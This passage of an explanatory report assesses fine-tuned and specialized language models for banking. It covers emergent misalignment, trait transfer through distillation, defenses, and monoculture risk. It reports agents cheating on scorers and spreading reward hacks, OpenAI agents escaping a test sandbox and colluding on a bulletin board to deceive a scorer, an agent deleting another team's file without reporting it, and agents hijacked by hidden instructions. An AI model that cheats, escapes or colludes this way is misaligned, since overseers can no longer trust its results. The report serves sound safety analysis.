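Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 (best). The difference between the two versions shows the effect of the security flaws, separate from any damage done by training on code in general. GPT-4o showed the effect clearly. The table gives the points that each open-weight model lost in two runs.

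| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No effect | No effect |

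Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes another study of open-weight models, which found misalignment in well under 1% of answers. Small models therefore seem to be at little risk from insecure code, but training on other subjects may be riskier. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on harmful medical data, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

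Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that behaved best beforehand deteriorated the most, which they take as a sign that the training weakens existing good behavior. Dubiński and colleagues discuss another explanation, in which the model learns to play a different character that would both sabotage a user's code and give bad medical advice. More safety training might restore weakened good behavior, but a learned character could stay in the weights and reappear in the right setting.

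Dubiński and colleagues' experiments favor the second possibility, at least in part. After training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But the behavior returned when they asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding tasks. With only 20% insecure code in the data, the rate was then 22.3%. A model trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations also passed the standard test but failed when the prompt looked like code.

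One of the original controls, the educational version of the insecure code, can also cause misalignment, though it had seemed not to. GPT-4.1 trained on it became misaligned when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

No firm would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but real data contains mistakes. Suppose some of the bank's old chat transcripts show staff misleading customers about fees, among thousands of honest answers. These results suggest that a model trained on the transcripts might pass a general safety test and still behave badly in conversations that resemble the misleading ones. Nobody seems to have run that exact experiment, and the rate of bad behavior might be tiny with so few bad examples. A careful firm would still include questions about fees in its safety test.

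### Traits passed on through distillation

Firms often save money by training a small model on another model's answers, but the small model can also learn traits unrelated to the task. In 2025, for example, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes became obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues reliably got this result with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it with Qwen2.5-7B. Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can spread in the same way.

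The effect occurs only when the teacher and the student share a base model or have nearly identical ones. When both start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights toward the teacher's. In an unrelated model the weights play different roles, so training on the same numbers does not move them this way.

A bank that trains Gemma on Claude's answers therefore runs little risk of passing on hidden traits, though Gemma can still learn faults that are visible in the text. The risk is greater if the bank uses one fine-tuned copy of Gemma to write training data for another. If the first copy has become less safe without the bank noticing, the second may become less safe too, and the bank wouldn't be able to tell by reading the data.

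*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning. If that's right, a firm might avoid it by paying to train every weight. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether low-rank fine-tuning explains the results on GPT models.

### What the defenses cost

The simplest defense is to add examples of refusal to the training data. When Qi and colleagues did this while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, 250 safety examples cut the share of replies with the worst score from 31.8% to 21.8%. The share was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so quadrupling the examples brought no further gain. Before fine-tuning, it had been 5.5%. Adding a few hundred examples is inexpensive, but in this test it reversed less than half of the increase that fine-tuning had caused.

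The content of safety training examples matters more than whether they are labeled as safety data. Paramkusham mixed in answers from a well-known collection of human preferences, and the two models with working refusals then complied with harmful requests more often than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 9.6 percentage points on average and 44.7 in one case. Most of the "safety" answers were helpful replies instead of refusals. The models also saw more training data on law and finance in this condition, which may account for some of the difference. FinRAG-12B learned to say "I don't know", but that is a different skill from refusing to help with fraud, and a bank shouldn't assume that training a model in one preserves the other.

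Other methods limit how fine-tuning can change the weights. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe SafeLoRA, which takes the difference between the weights of a model with safety training and the same model without it, and treats this difference as the direction of safety. If a LoRA update strays too far from that direction, SafeLoRA projects the update back onto it. *RefusalGuard* reports that a related method preserved refusals much better than standard LoRA did, with slightly lower scores on the task. *SAFE-DRIFT* instead chooses training examples that cause fewer side effects, with some loss of accuracy on medical questions. Making the update smaller isn't enough to keep a model safe. In *Lost in Refusal*, applying a quarter of the original update still raised the rate of unsafe Korean answers by 4.0 points.

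Stopping training early is a defense against emergent misalignment in particular. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered its task. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping before it appeared preserved at least 90% of the skill, and in the other two it preserved 75% and 87%. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, so they shrank the training steps to 3% of the usual size, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the skill. To know when to stop, a firm has to test for misalignment throughout training. Stopping early also didn't protect Qwen3-235B against prompts designed to provoke misalignment.

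A firm can also repair a model's safety after fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi use the original model to compute a small change to the weights, then add it to each fine-tuned version without further training. On the Llama models, this improved safety scores by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 they had lost. On the Qwen models, the gains came with a sharper trade-off against needless refusals and general ability. These figures are uncertain, because the three models that judged every answer all agreed only about 22% of the time. For the smallest models, relying on one judge instead of the majority could erase the gain or turn it into a loss.

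Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can screen customers' training data. Qi and colleagues tested this on 100 openly harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, although GPT-4 caught every example when they used it as a judge. Screening has probably improved since 2023, but better detection of harmful text wouldn't stop harmless data from weakening a model's safety by accident. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples pass such filters because they contain nothing to detect, and cites research in which as few as 100 of them severely weakened a model's safety. Screening also requires the service to inspect the customer's data, which a bank may not allow. And if a firm downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own machines, no outside service screens the data.

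The remaining option is to test the finished model, which works whatever caused the damage. Running a few hundred harmful requests takes very little computing compared with training, but judging the answers takes more care. The bank should read a sample of the answers itself, test in every language its customers use, and include prompts that resemble its training data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also recommends several rounds of fine-tuning and tests at a range of settings. This multiplies the training cost but may be worthwhile, because Paramkusham found that three runs differing only in their random starting point left Gemma complying with 2%, 15% and 70% of harmful requests.

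### Do firms test again?

There seems to be no published survey of how often firms rerun safety tests after fine-tuning. Surveys do count the firms that train models, but a firm can report that it fine-tunes without having checked whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

The nearest evidence comes from the pages that accompany models on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 models that people had made from four small base models. They filtered the pages by keyword, had a language model read those that remained, and found that 147 (about 5%) described any safety aim or measure. For models made from Llama-3.1-8B, 324 out of 3,353 did (nearly 10%). These numbers probably overstate how many people tested for safety, since a stated aim was enough to count, and they counted a note about removing refusals as a safety note.

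*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 pages from the same site, for models of many kinds, and found that they often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth. Larger samples of documentation therefore wouldn't settle the matter. Many of the people who post models there are hobbyists or researchers, though, and a bank or its vendor might test thoroughly and publish nothing.

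Firms may also skip the test because they trust the original developer's safety work. Qi and colleagues imagine an education company that relies on that work when it fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high school students. The company's own checks would presumably cover whether the chatbot explains algebra correctly, and a model can pass those even if it now refuses fewer harmful requests. The tests that Thomson Reuters has described for Thomson, for example, measure the quality of its legal answers and wouldn't detect this change.

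*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* concludes that governance can't rely on tests of the base model alone, because fine-tuning can cause failures both inside and outside the field a firm cares about. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a developer's safety document should apply only to the exact version it describes, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model and passes it on should have to update or replace the document with new test results. If Backbase followed that rule with FinRAG-12B, each bank would receive safety results for the model it would run, instead of Google's results for Gemma.

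## Are many specialized models safer than a few general ones?

Very narrow models are safer in at least one way. A classifier that can only sort a bank's messages into categories can't write malware. But firms usually make specialized language models by fine-tuning general ones, which probably leaves most of the broad abilities in place. Each new model also has to be tested. Relying on a few general models is risky too, because a fault in a popular model can affect every firm that uses it.

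### The argument from narrowness

Drexler set out the original argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each of which performs tasks for people. Many people who worried about highly capable AI at the time instead pictured a single mind-like agent with its own goals. In Drexler's proposal, one service might translate documents while another designs machine parts, and some would develop new services as people needed them. Together the services could do whatever a general agent could, without any one of them having to be a general agent.

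Drexler expected this arrangement to be easier to control. Developers can limit what a system does by limiting the information and resources it receives, and optimizing it hard for one task can also constrain its other abilities. Separate services can compete with and check one another. Drexler's example of a safe service was a language translation system, which could become far better than any human translator without becoming dangerous. A good translator needs to know a lot about the world, so the argument can apply to a model with broad knowledge as long as its task is bounded.

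For a firm, the argument is partly about what the model can do, and general models do have dangerous abilities. Government testers had the open-weight Kimi K3 carry out a simulated attack on a company's network, and TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average, versus step 11 for GLM 5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A bank that runs Kimi K3 to answer questions about overdrafts also has a model with that ability on its machines.

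Safety training helps, but whether a model refuses can depend on how the request is worded. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM 5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals. A model that never learned to write attacks doesn't have this weakness, so the bank's message classifier can at worst return the wrong label.

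Fine-tuned general models don't get the same benefit. If the bank trained Kimi K3 on its customers' questions, the result would count as a specialized model, but it would probably keep most of its hacking skill, and the training might weaken its refusals. FinRAG-12B is less of a worry, probably more because of its small size than its banking training. The 12-billion-parameter model it started from was presumably never good at hacking.

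Narrow models often need fewer permissions, which is another part of the argument that they are safer. But the firm sets the permissions, whatever model it uses. A general model that can only look up account balances can't move money, while Ryt Bank's small specialized model carries out transfers once the customer approves them. The advantage comes from giving a model a narrow job, which makes it easier to keep its permissions narrow. An agent that handles a mortgage dispute from start to finish may need access to messages, accounts and payments, and anyone who tricks it can try to misuse all three.

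Narrow models are also easier to test. For a classifier with 77 labels, the bank can count how often the model confuses a lost card with a stolen one and decide whether that error rate is acceptable. A general assistant can return any text, so the bank can test only a sample of its possible outputs. Fine-tuning the assistant doesn't change this unless the bank also restricts what the assistant can output.

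### Narrow parts can make a broad system

A common reply to Drexler is that dangerous abilities can reappear when firms connect narrow systems. Suppose the bank has one model that reads email, another that looks up accounts and a third that prepares payments. None of them can steal a customer's money alone, but once connected, they may be able to send money because a stranger requested it by email. The bank could have tested each model thoroughly and still missed this risk.

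Drexler accepted that the services model "brings ample risks". AI services could help people build dangerous agents or give bad actors new powers, and he wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior in a collection of services needed further study. But he was fairly optimistic about the risk that systems would collude against their users, arguing that such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt.

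More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading general models. The agents could see their teammates' earlier work, and some cheated to pass an automatic check. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% did even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

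Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A firm that uses one agent to check another's work is counting on the two to fail independently, and these results suggest that they may not.

A larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test that should have kept them offline and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. These were general agents working on a hacking test, so the case doesn't fairly test Drexler's proposal. A classifier that sees only a message and returns only a label can't read or post on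 a bulletin board, but the risk arises once a firm lets its models exchange free text.

Another objection is that markets reward generality. Drexler's report came out in early 2019, before firms could cheaply adapt a large language model to almost any job. A firm that trains a separate model from scratch for each task must pay to teach each one language. Backbase could make FinRAG-12B cheaply because Google had already paid to train Gemma. Specialized services have appeared, as Drexler expected, but many are built on a small number of general models and may inherit their faults.

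Customers also value a system that can take on unfamiliar jobs. Drexler argued that competition gives firms little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. That may still be right, but firms can still prefer general agents for ordinary work, and the growing use of cheap general models suggests that many do. This preference doesn't make a collection of narrow models less safe, but it does make such a collection unlikely to become the norm just because it would be easier to control.

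### Do cheap models behave worse?

Safety tests of current models seem to offer a direct comparison. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

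Gray Swan reports that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, but it also belongs to an older generation than Neon, so the comparison can't separate the effect of price from that of generation. It also can't show whether specialization matters, because both are general models.

Other results in the same test suggest that the developer and version matter. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, led by GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. They included models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).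 But the two models with the highest rates, Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, were closed.

The test has 25 scenarios, so the uncertainty is large. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found cheating in all the models it checked during hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. Differences this small could be chance, so the newer versions may have been no better than the older ones. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cheating. The Decoder reports that AISI attributes much of the behavior to how developers train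 their models, including alignment training, and not to ability alone.

A cheap model can also be one of the hardest to manipulate. Cisco tested 15 closed models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. Attackers who could send several messages succeeded 7.89% of the time against Amazon's inexpensive Nova 2 Lite, the lowest rate of the 15, and 73.35% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. Where single-message and multi-message results differed widely, most models did worse over several messages, but Amazon's Nova models did worse against a single message.

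A single setting can matter more than the choice of model. Cisco reported that turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 percentage points.

| Models compared | Result | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon (Faisal) | Cheated in 62.8% and 8.0% of runs | Price tier and generation |
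| Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 (Faisal) | Cheated in 14.1% and 4.1% of runs | Version |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite (Cisco) | 73.35% and 7.89% of multi-message attacks succeeded | Developer and price tier |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off and on (Cisco) | 88.30% and about 43.5% of multi-message attacks succeeded | One setting |

Government tests of open-weight models have a similar problem. They cover agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. For the bank, this could be a customer's uploaded letter containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to send account details elsewhere.

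In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

By July 2026, the best open-weight models had improved. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM 5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked on the final test. An automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks eventually succeeded. GLM 5.2 resisted it longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

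This comparison still reflects safeguards as well as models. CAISI tested the closed models with the extra safeguards their developers provide to the public, such as filters that screen requests. It ran the open-weight models without any, as a firm hosting them itself would receive them. The results are useful to a bank choosing between those two arrangements, but some of the gap may come from the filters, and the bank could add its own.

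A firm also can't use one safety score to predict another. Neither openness nor resistance to hijacking predicts how much a model cheats. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting planted instructions, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated less.

None of these tests compares a specialized model with the general model it came from. CAISI says it didn't test altered versions of any model. The cleanest experiment would give both models the same tools, permissions and filters, then count how often each cheated or followed a planted instruction. Researchers have made similar comparisons for refusals, with mixed but mostly worrying results. There is too little evidence on how specialization affects cheating and hijacking for a firm to assume that its fine-tuned agent is either safer or less safe than its base model.

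### When every firm uses the same model

So far the comparison has been between individual models. A different risk appears when many firms use the same model, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same person is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

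or 0.1%. If they use one model on the same information, it is 10%. For 1,000 creditworthy applicants, the outcomes look like this:

| Lenders that wrongly reject the applicant | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 people | 900 people |
| One | 243 people | 0 |
| Two | 27 people | 0 |
| All three | 1 person | 100 people |

The lenders make 300 wrong decisions in both cases. With independent models, nearly everyone can get a loan by applying elsewhere. With a shared model, 100 people can't get one anywhere, although more people pass all three checks. Even if the shared model wrongly rejected only 5% of applicants, all three lenders would reject 50 people, compared with one person under three independent models that each wrongly reject 10%.

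Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a related result about firms that compete to hire. In their model, each firm ranks the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own independent judgment, and the firms then choose in turn. If the algorithm is more accurate than a firm's own judgment, each firm may do best by adopting it, yet the firms can make worse hires overall when all of them use it. A firm that chooses later from the shared list is subject to the same ranking mistakes as the first firm, while an independent ranking, even a slightly less accurate one, might identify a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked.

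Buying models from different developers doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both miss a multiple-choice question. On a test with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The 71 models in one set agreed 60% of the time. Another set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

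Some of this agreement is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and two unrelated capable models might both give them. But some pairs agreed suspiciously often. A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. A bank that bought both as a precaution would have gained almost no extra protection, at least on questions like these.

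More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis of the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of their shared errors. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to

60.2 + 5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6 = 73.7%

Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. The models are old, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Still, the pattern suggests that if firms all upgrade to the best available models, they may be giving up some diversity for accuracy.

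Kim and colleagues also simulated a hiring market, using real resumes and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, a given person would have a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of getting no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms used the same model and the same job description, they would pick the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. Some of the 20% were probably rejected correctly because they were poor fits.

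In a version of the simulation where each firm could hire only one person, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from different companies, whose greater accuracy outweighed their more similar errors. When firms shared one model, the people who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the same applicants received many offers and could choose. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job if the firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model.

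Financial regulators worry about both shared models and shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing move together. It also listed reliance on a few service providers as a vulnerability. These problems can occur separately. If several banks download Kimi and run it themselves, they don't depend on a common host, but they can still make the same errors. Running different models on one cloud service may make their errors differ, but the banks could all lose service at once. A supplier can also withdraw a model, as the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed.

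Diversity is less clearly good when the threat is an attacker. A rejected borrower needs only one lender to get the decision right, while a thief needs only one bank to get it wrong. Suppose 100 banks each have an assistant with a 1% chance of falling for a particular trick. If the assistants fail independently, the chance that at least one bank falls for it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose a scammer tries the same trick on 100 banks, and it has a 1% chance of working on any given bank's AI assistant. If the banks use different assistants that fail independently, the trick will usually work at a few banks at most. If they all use the same assistant, there is a 1% chance that it works at all 100 banks, and otherwise it works at none. The expected number of victims is one in both cases. Regulators may reasonably prefer the frequent small losses, since a single bank's loss is easier to absorb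 than simultaneous losses across the system. An individual bank gains less from using a different assistant, because its own chance of loss is 1% either way.

Real attacks fall between these extremes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Some attacks worked across several models, and those that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not vice versa. Adding a second model to a system therefore gives some protection against weak attacks, but it can also give attackers an easier way in if the new model is less resistant.

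### Does fine-tuning restore diversity?

Three lenders could try to avoid monoculture by each fine-tuning the same open-weight model on their own data. Their models would differ, but they would not necessarily be independent.

Return to the 10% error rate, and suppose that half of each lender's wrong rejections come from a flaw in the base model that fine-tuning leaves untouched. The flaw makes all three reject the same 5% of creditworthy applicants. For everyone else, each lender makes independent mistakes at a rate of 5.26%, which keeps its total at 10%. The share of people whom all three reject is then

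0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 5.01%

This is half the rate for a single shared model but about 50 times the rate for independent ones. Nearly all of it comes from the inherited flaw. The lenders would have to remove that flaw to get most of the benefit of diversity, and more variation in their other mistakes would make almost no difference.

Kim and colleagues found that, among the 349 models, having the same base architecture was associated with 7.6 points more agreement on wrong answers. Architecture is only a rough guide to how related two models are, because developers can train models of the same design separately. Closely related models can be much more alike. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them a version that can also read images, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

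The 7.6 points are also small compared with the agreement between unrelated models. Models of average accuracy with different architectures and developers chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, roughly three times the rate for random choice. A lender that switches to an unrelated base model will probably get errors that are more independent than if it fine-tuned the same base again, but it shouldn't expect anything close to the 0.1% in the example.

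*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linked fine-tuned models to the ones they came from, and found large family trees of open-weight models. Models in the same family shared more traits than unrelated models did. Two models made from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent, because people who fine-tune models often change them in the same direction.

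Their analysis relied on the models' descriptions and listed properties, such as licenses and languages, and didn't test whether the models make the same mistakes. But it suggests a problem for banks that hope fine-tuning will make their models different from one another. The banks all want a model that answers banking questions politely and follows similar rules, and they may buy training data from the same vendors or generate it with the same general model. Their assistants could become more alike in some respects even as each moves further from Gemma.

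Fine-tuning can also create less useful variation. Paramkusham's three near-identical training runs, for example, produced models with very different refusal rates. If three banks each used a different one of those models, the banks' models would be diverse, but customers and regulators would be better off if all three banks used the safest one.

### Who tests all the variants?

When a few models are widely used, outside organizations can at least examine them closely. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models, and its cheating test covers 20. CAISI published a detailed assessment of GLM 5.2 about three weeks after its release. No outside organization could do this for every fine-tuned model, given that Han and Takahashi counted 3,353 made from Llama-3.1-8B alone.

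If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester who runs it 300 times has about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehavior, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A tester therefore needs roughly 300 clean runs to be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. Doing this for all 3,353 Llama variants would take about a million runs, for one type of misbehavior in one language. Testers would have to repeat the work for each new version of the base model.

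Computers could handle a million short conversations, but judging them is harder, and testers would almost certainly use another model to do it. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Some judges especially overrated models from the same company. If the bank uses one version of Gemma to grade another, both may miss the same problem. People should check at least a sample of the results, preferably including some that the judge approved.

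The problem is smaller than the number of variants suggests. Many models on Hugging Face are experiments that no firm will ever use, and some differ from the original only in file format. Firms that share a specialized model can also share the cost of testing it, as they do the cost of training. The more than 40 institutions that use FinRAG-12B could pay for one thorough safety test of the model and then check their own documents and settings. Firms can also test the simplest models cheaply. The bank's message classifier needs tests for wrong labels but not for dangerous instructions, because it only assigns labels.

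A general model can also behave differently at each firm, even when nobody changes its weights, because firms add different prompts, documents and tools. In Cisco's test, changing one setting moved Grok's result by nearly 45 points. A thousand banks that use GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore have a thousand different assistants. Astra's 0.8% cheating rate applies to Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, so a bank that gives Astra access to its payment system still has to test what happens when a customer's letter contains an instruction to send money.

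## Where can each safety measure be applied?

Suppose a customer uploads a letter to a bank's AI assistant, and the letter contains hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. The developer could have trained the model to ignore such instructions, a cloud host could scan the letter, and the bank could block the assistant from paying new recipients. Whether each of them can do so depends on who holds the model's weights, who sees the text and who controls the payment system.

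### Before the bank gets the model

The developer can filter dangerous material out of a model's training text before pretraining, the first long round of training. Only the developer can do this, because it has to happen before the model exists. Filtering is suited to preventing harms that require specialist knowledge, such as making a pathogen more dangerous. It does little to prevent fraud, since a model can probably learn to write a convincing phishing email from ordinary business letters.

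Safety training requires access to the model's weights and examples of good behavior. The developer does most of it, but a modifier that holds the weights can add more. This training works against requests that look harmful, such as one for a forged payslip, and it can make a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in documents. It's weaker when the request looks innocent. A scammer might ask for a polite payment reminder, which the model has no reason to refuse, and then send it to thousands of people who owe nothing.

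Testing needs only a copy of the model or access to it over a network, so the developer, a government institute and the bank can all do it. Tests can reveal almost any kind of harm, but only if the testers think to look for it, and somebody still has to fix what they find. With an open-weight model, the developer has to finish this work before release and also test what other people could turn the model into. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI assessed how well the model resisted tampering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model from OpenAI on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, and that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well.

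Such comparisons help a developer judge what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, or how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes staged releases, in which the developer first gives people partial access and watches for unexpected uses, then publishes the weights.

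A fine-tuning service has both the customer's training data and the finished model, so it can check either. Microsoft, for example, tests fine-tuned versions of the models it sells directly. It checks them for harmful responses and records only whether each version is fit to deploy. A bank that fine-tunes Gemma on its own machines has to run this test itself.

### While the bank is using it

Input and output filters are separate programs, usually classifiers, that check the customer's question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the customer. Anyone who handles the text can run one. A filter can catch a harmful answer even after the model has produced it, but Casper and colleagues point out that people who run a model themselves can trivially switch its filters off. The bank can therefore use filters to guard against misuse by its customers, but not to stop a criminal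 who has downloaded the same model.

Account monitoring compares many requests over time. Someone planning a fraud might ask for one harmless-looking piece of it each day, and a filter that reads one message at a time would miss the pattern. The monitor needs stored text, or at least stored warnings, and a way to link them to an account. When a bank's customers use a model from a developer such as Anthropic, the developer may see the bank as a single account. The bank knows which customer typed each question, so it is better placed to catch a dishonest customer. The developer is better placed to notice the same trick at many banks.

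The bank can apply limits on tools and permissions because it controls the software that carries out the model's requests. That software needs access only to the requested action. If it blocks every payment to a new recipient, the hidden instruction in the letter fails even though the model followed it. These limits don't prevent the assistant from misleading a customer about fees.

Human review can catch mistakes that no rule anticipated if the reviewer sees the proposed action and enough of the conversation to judge it, but it's expensive. If staff spent 30 seconds on each of a million messages a month, the bank would need about 8,300 hours, or 52 full-time employees. Reviewing only the 1% that involve an unusual payment would take about 83 hours. Ryt Bank has customers approve their own transfers, which is much cheaper but gives less protection when a scammer has deceived the customer.

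Incident reporting comes too late to protect the first victim but may protect later ones. It requires somebody to notice the problem and somebody else to be able to act on the report. The bank has the conversation records, while the developer usually has the skill to retrain the model. Withdrawing a model requires control of the computers it runs on or of the keys that give customers access. Withdrawal stops all the harm the model does, including kinds nobody understands yet, but also stops all its legitimate uses.

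### How the build changes who can act

The table shows who can apply each measure in the five builds of the bank's assistant.

| Measure | (a) Closed general model | (b) Open-weight model on a cloud host | (c) Fine-tuned model on the bank's machines | (d) Small classifier | (e) Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Developer | Developer; the effect stays in the weights | Developer; the effect survived ordinary fine-tuning in tests | Bank chooses all the data | As for each model |
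| Safety training | Developer | Developer; anyone with a copy can undo it | Developer; fine-tuning may weaken it, and a modifier can add more | Not needed | As for each model |
| Testing before release | Developer, outside testers, bank | The same, but nobody can repair every copy afterward | Bank or modifier must test again | Bank, for wrong labels | Bank must also test the routing |
| Check by a fine-tuning service | Not needed | Not needed | None, unless an outside service does the training | None | As for each model |
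| Input and output filters | Developer or cloud partner; bank | Host; bank | Bank | Bank, with little to filter | Router's operator, each host, bank |
| Account monitoring | Developer or cloud partner; bank | Host; bank | Bank | Bank | Each host sees part of the traffic; the router's operator can see all of it |
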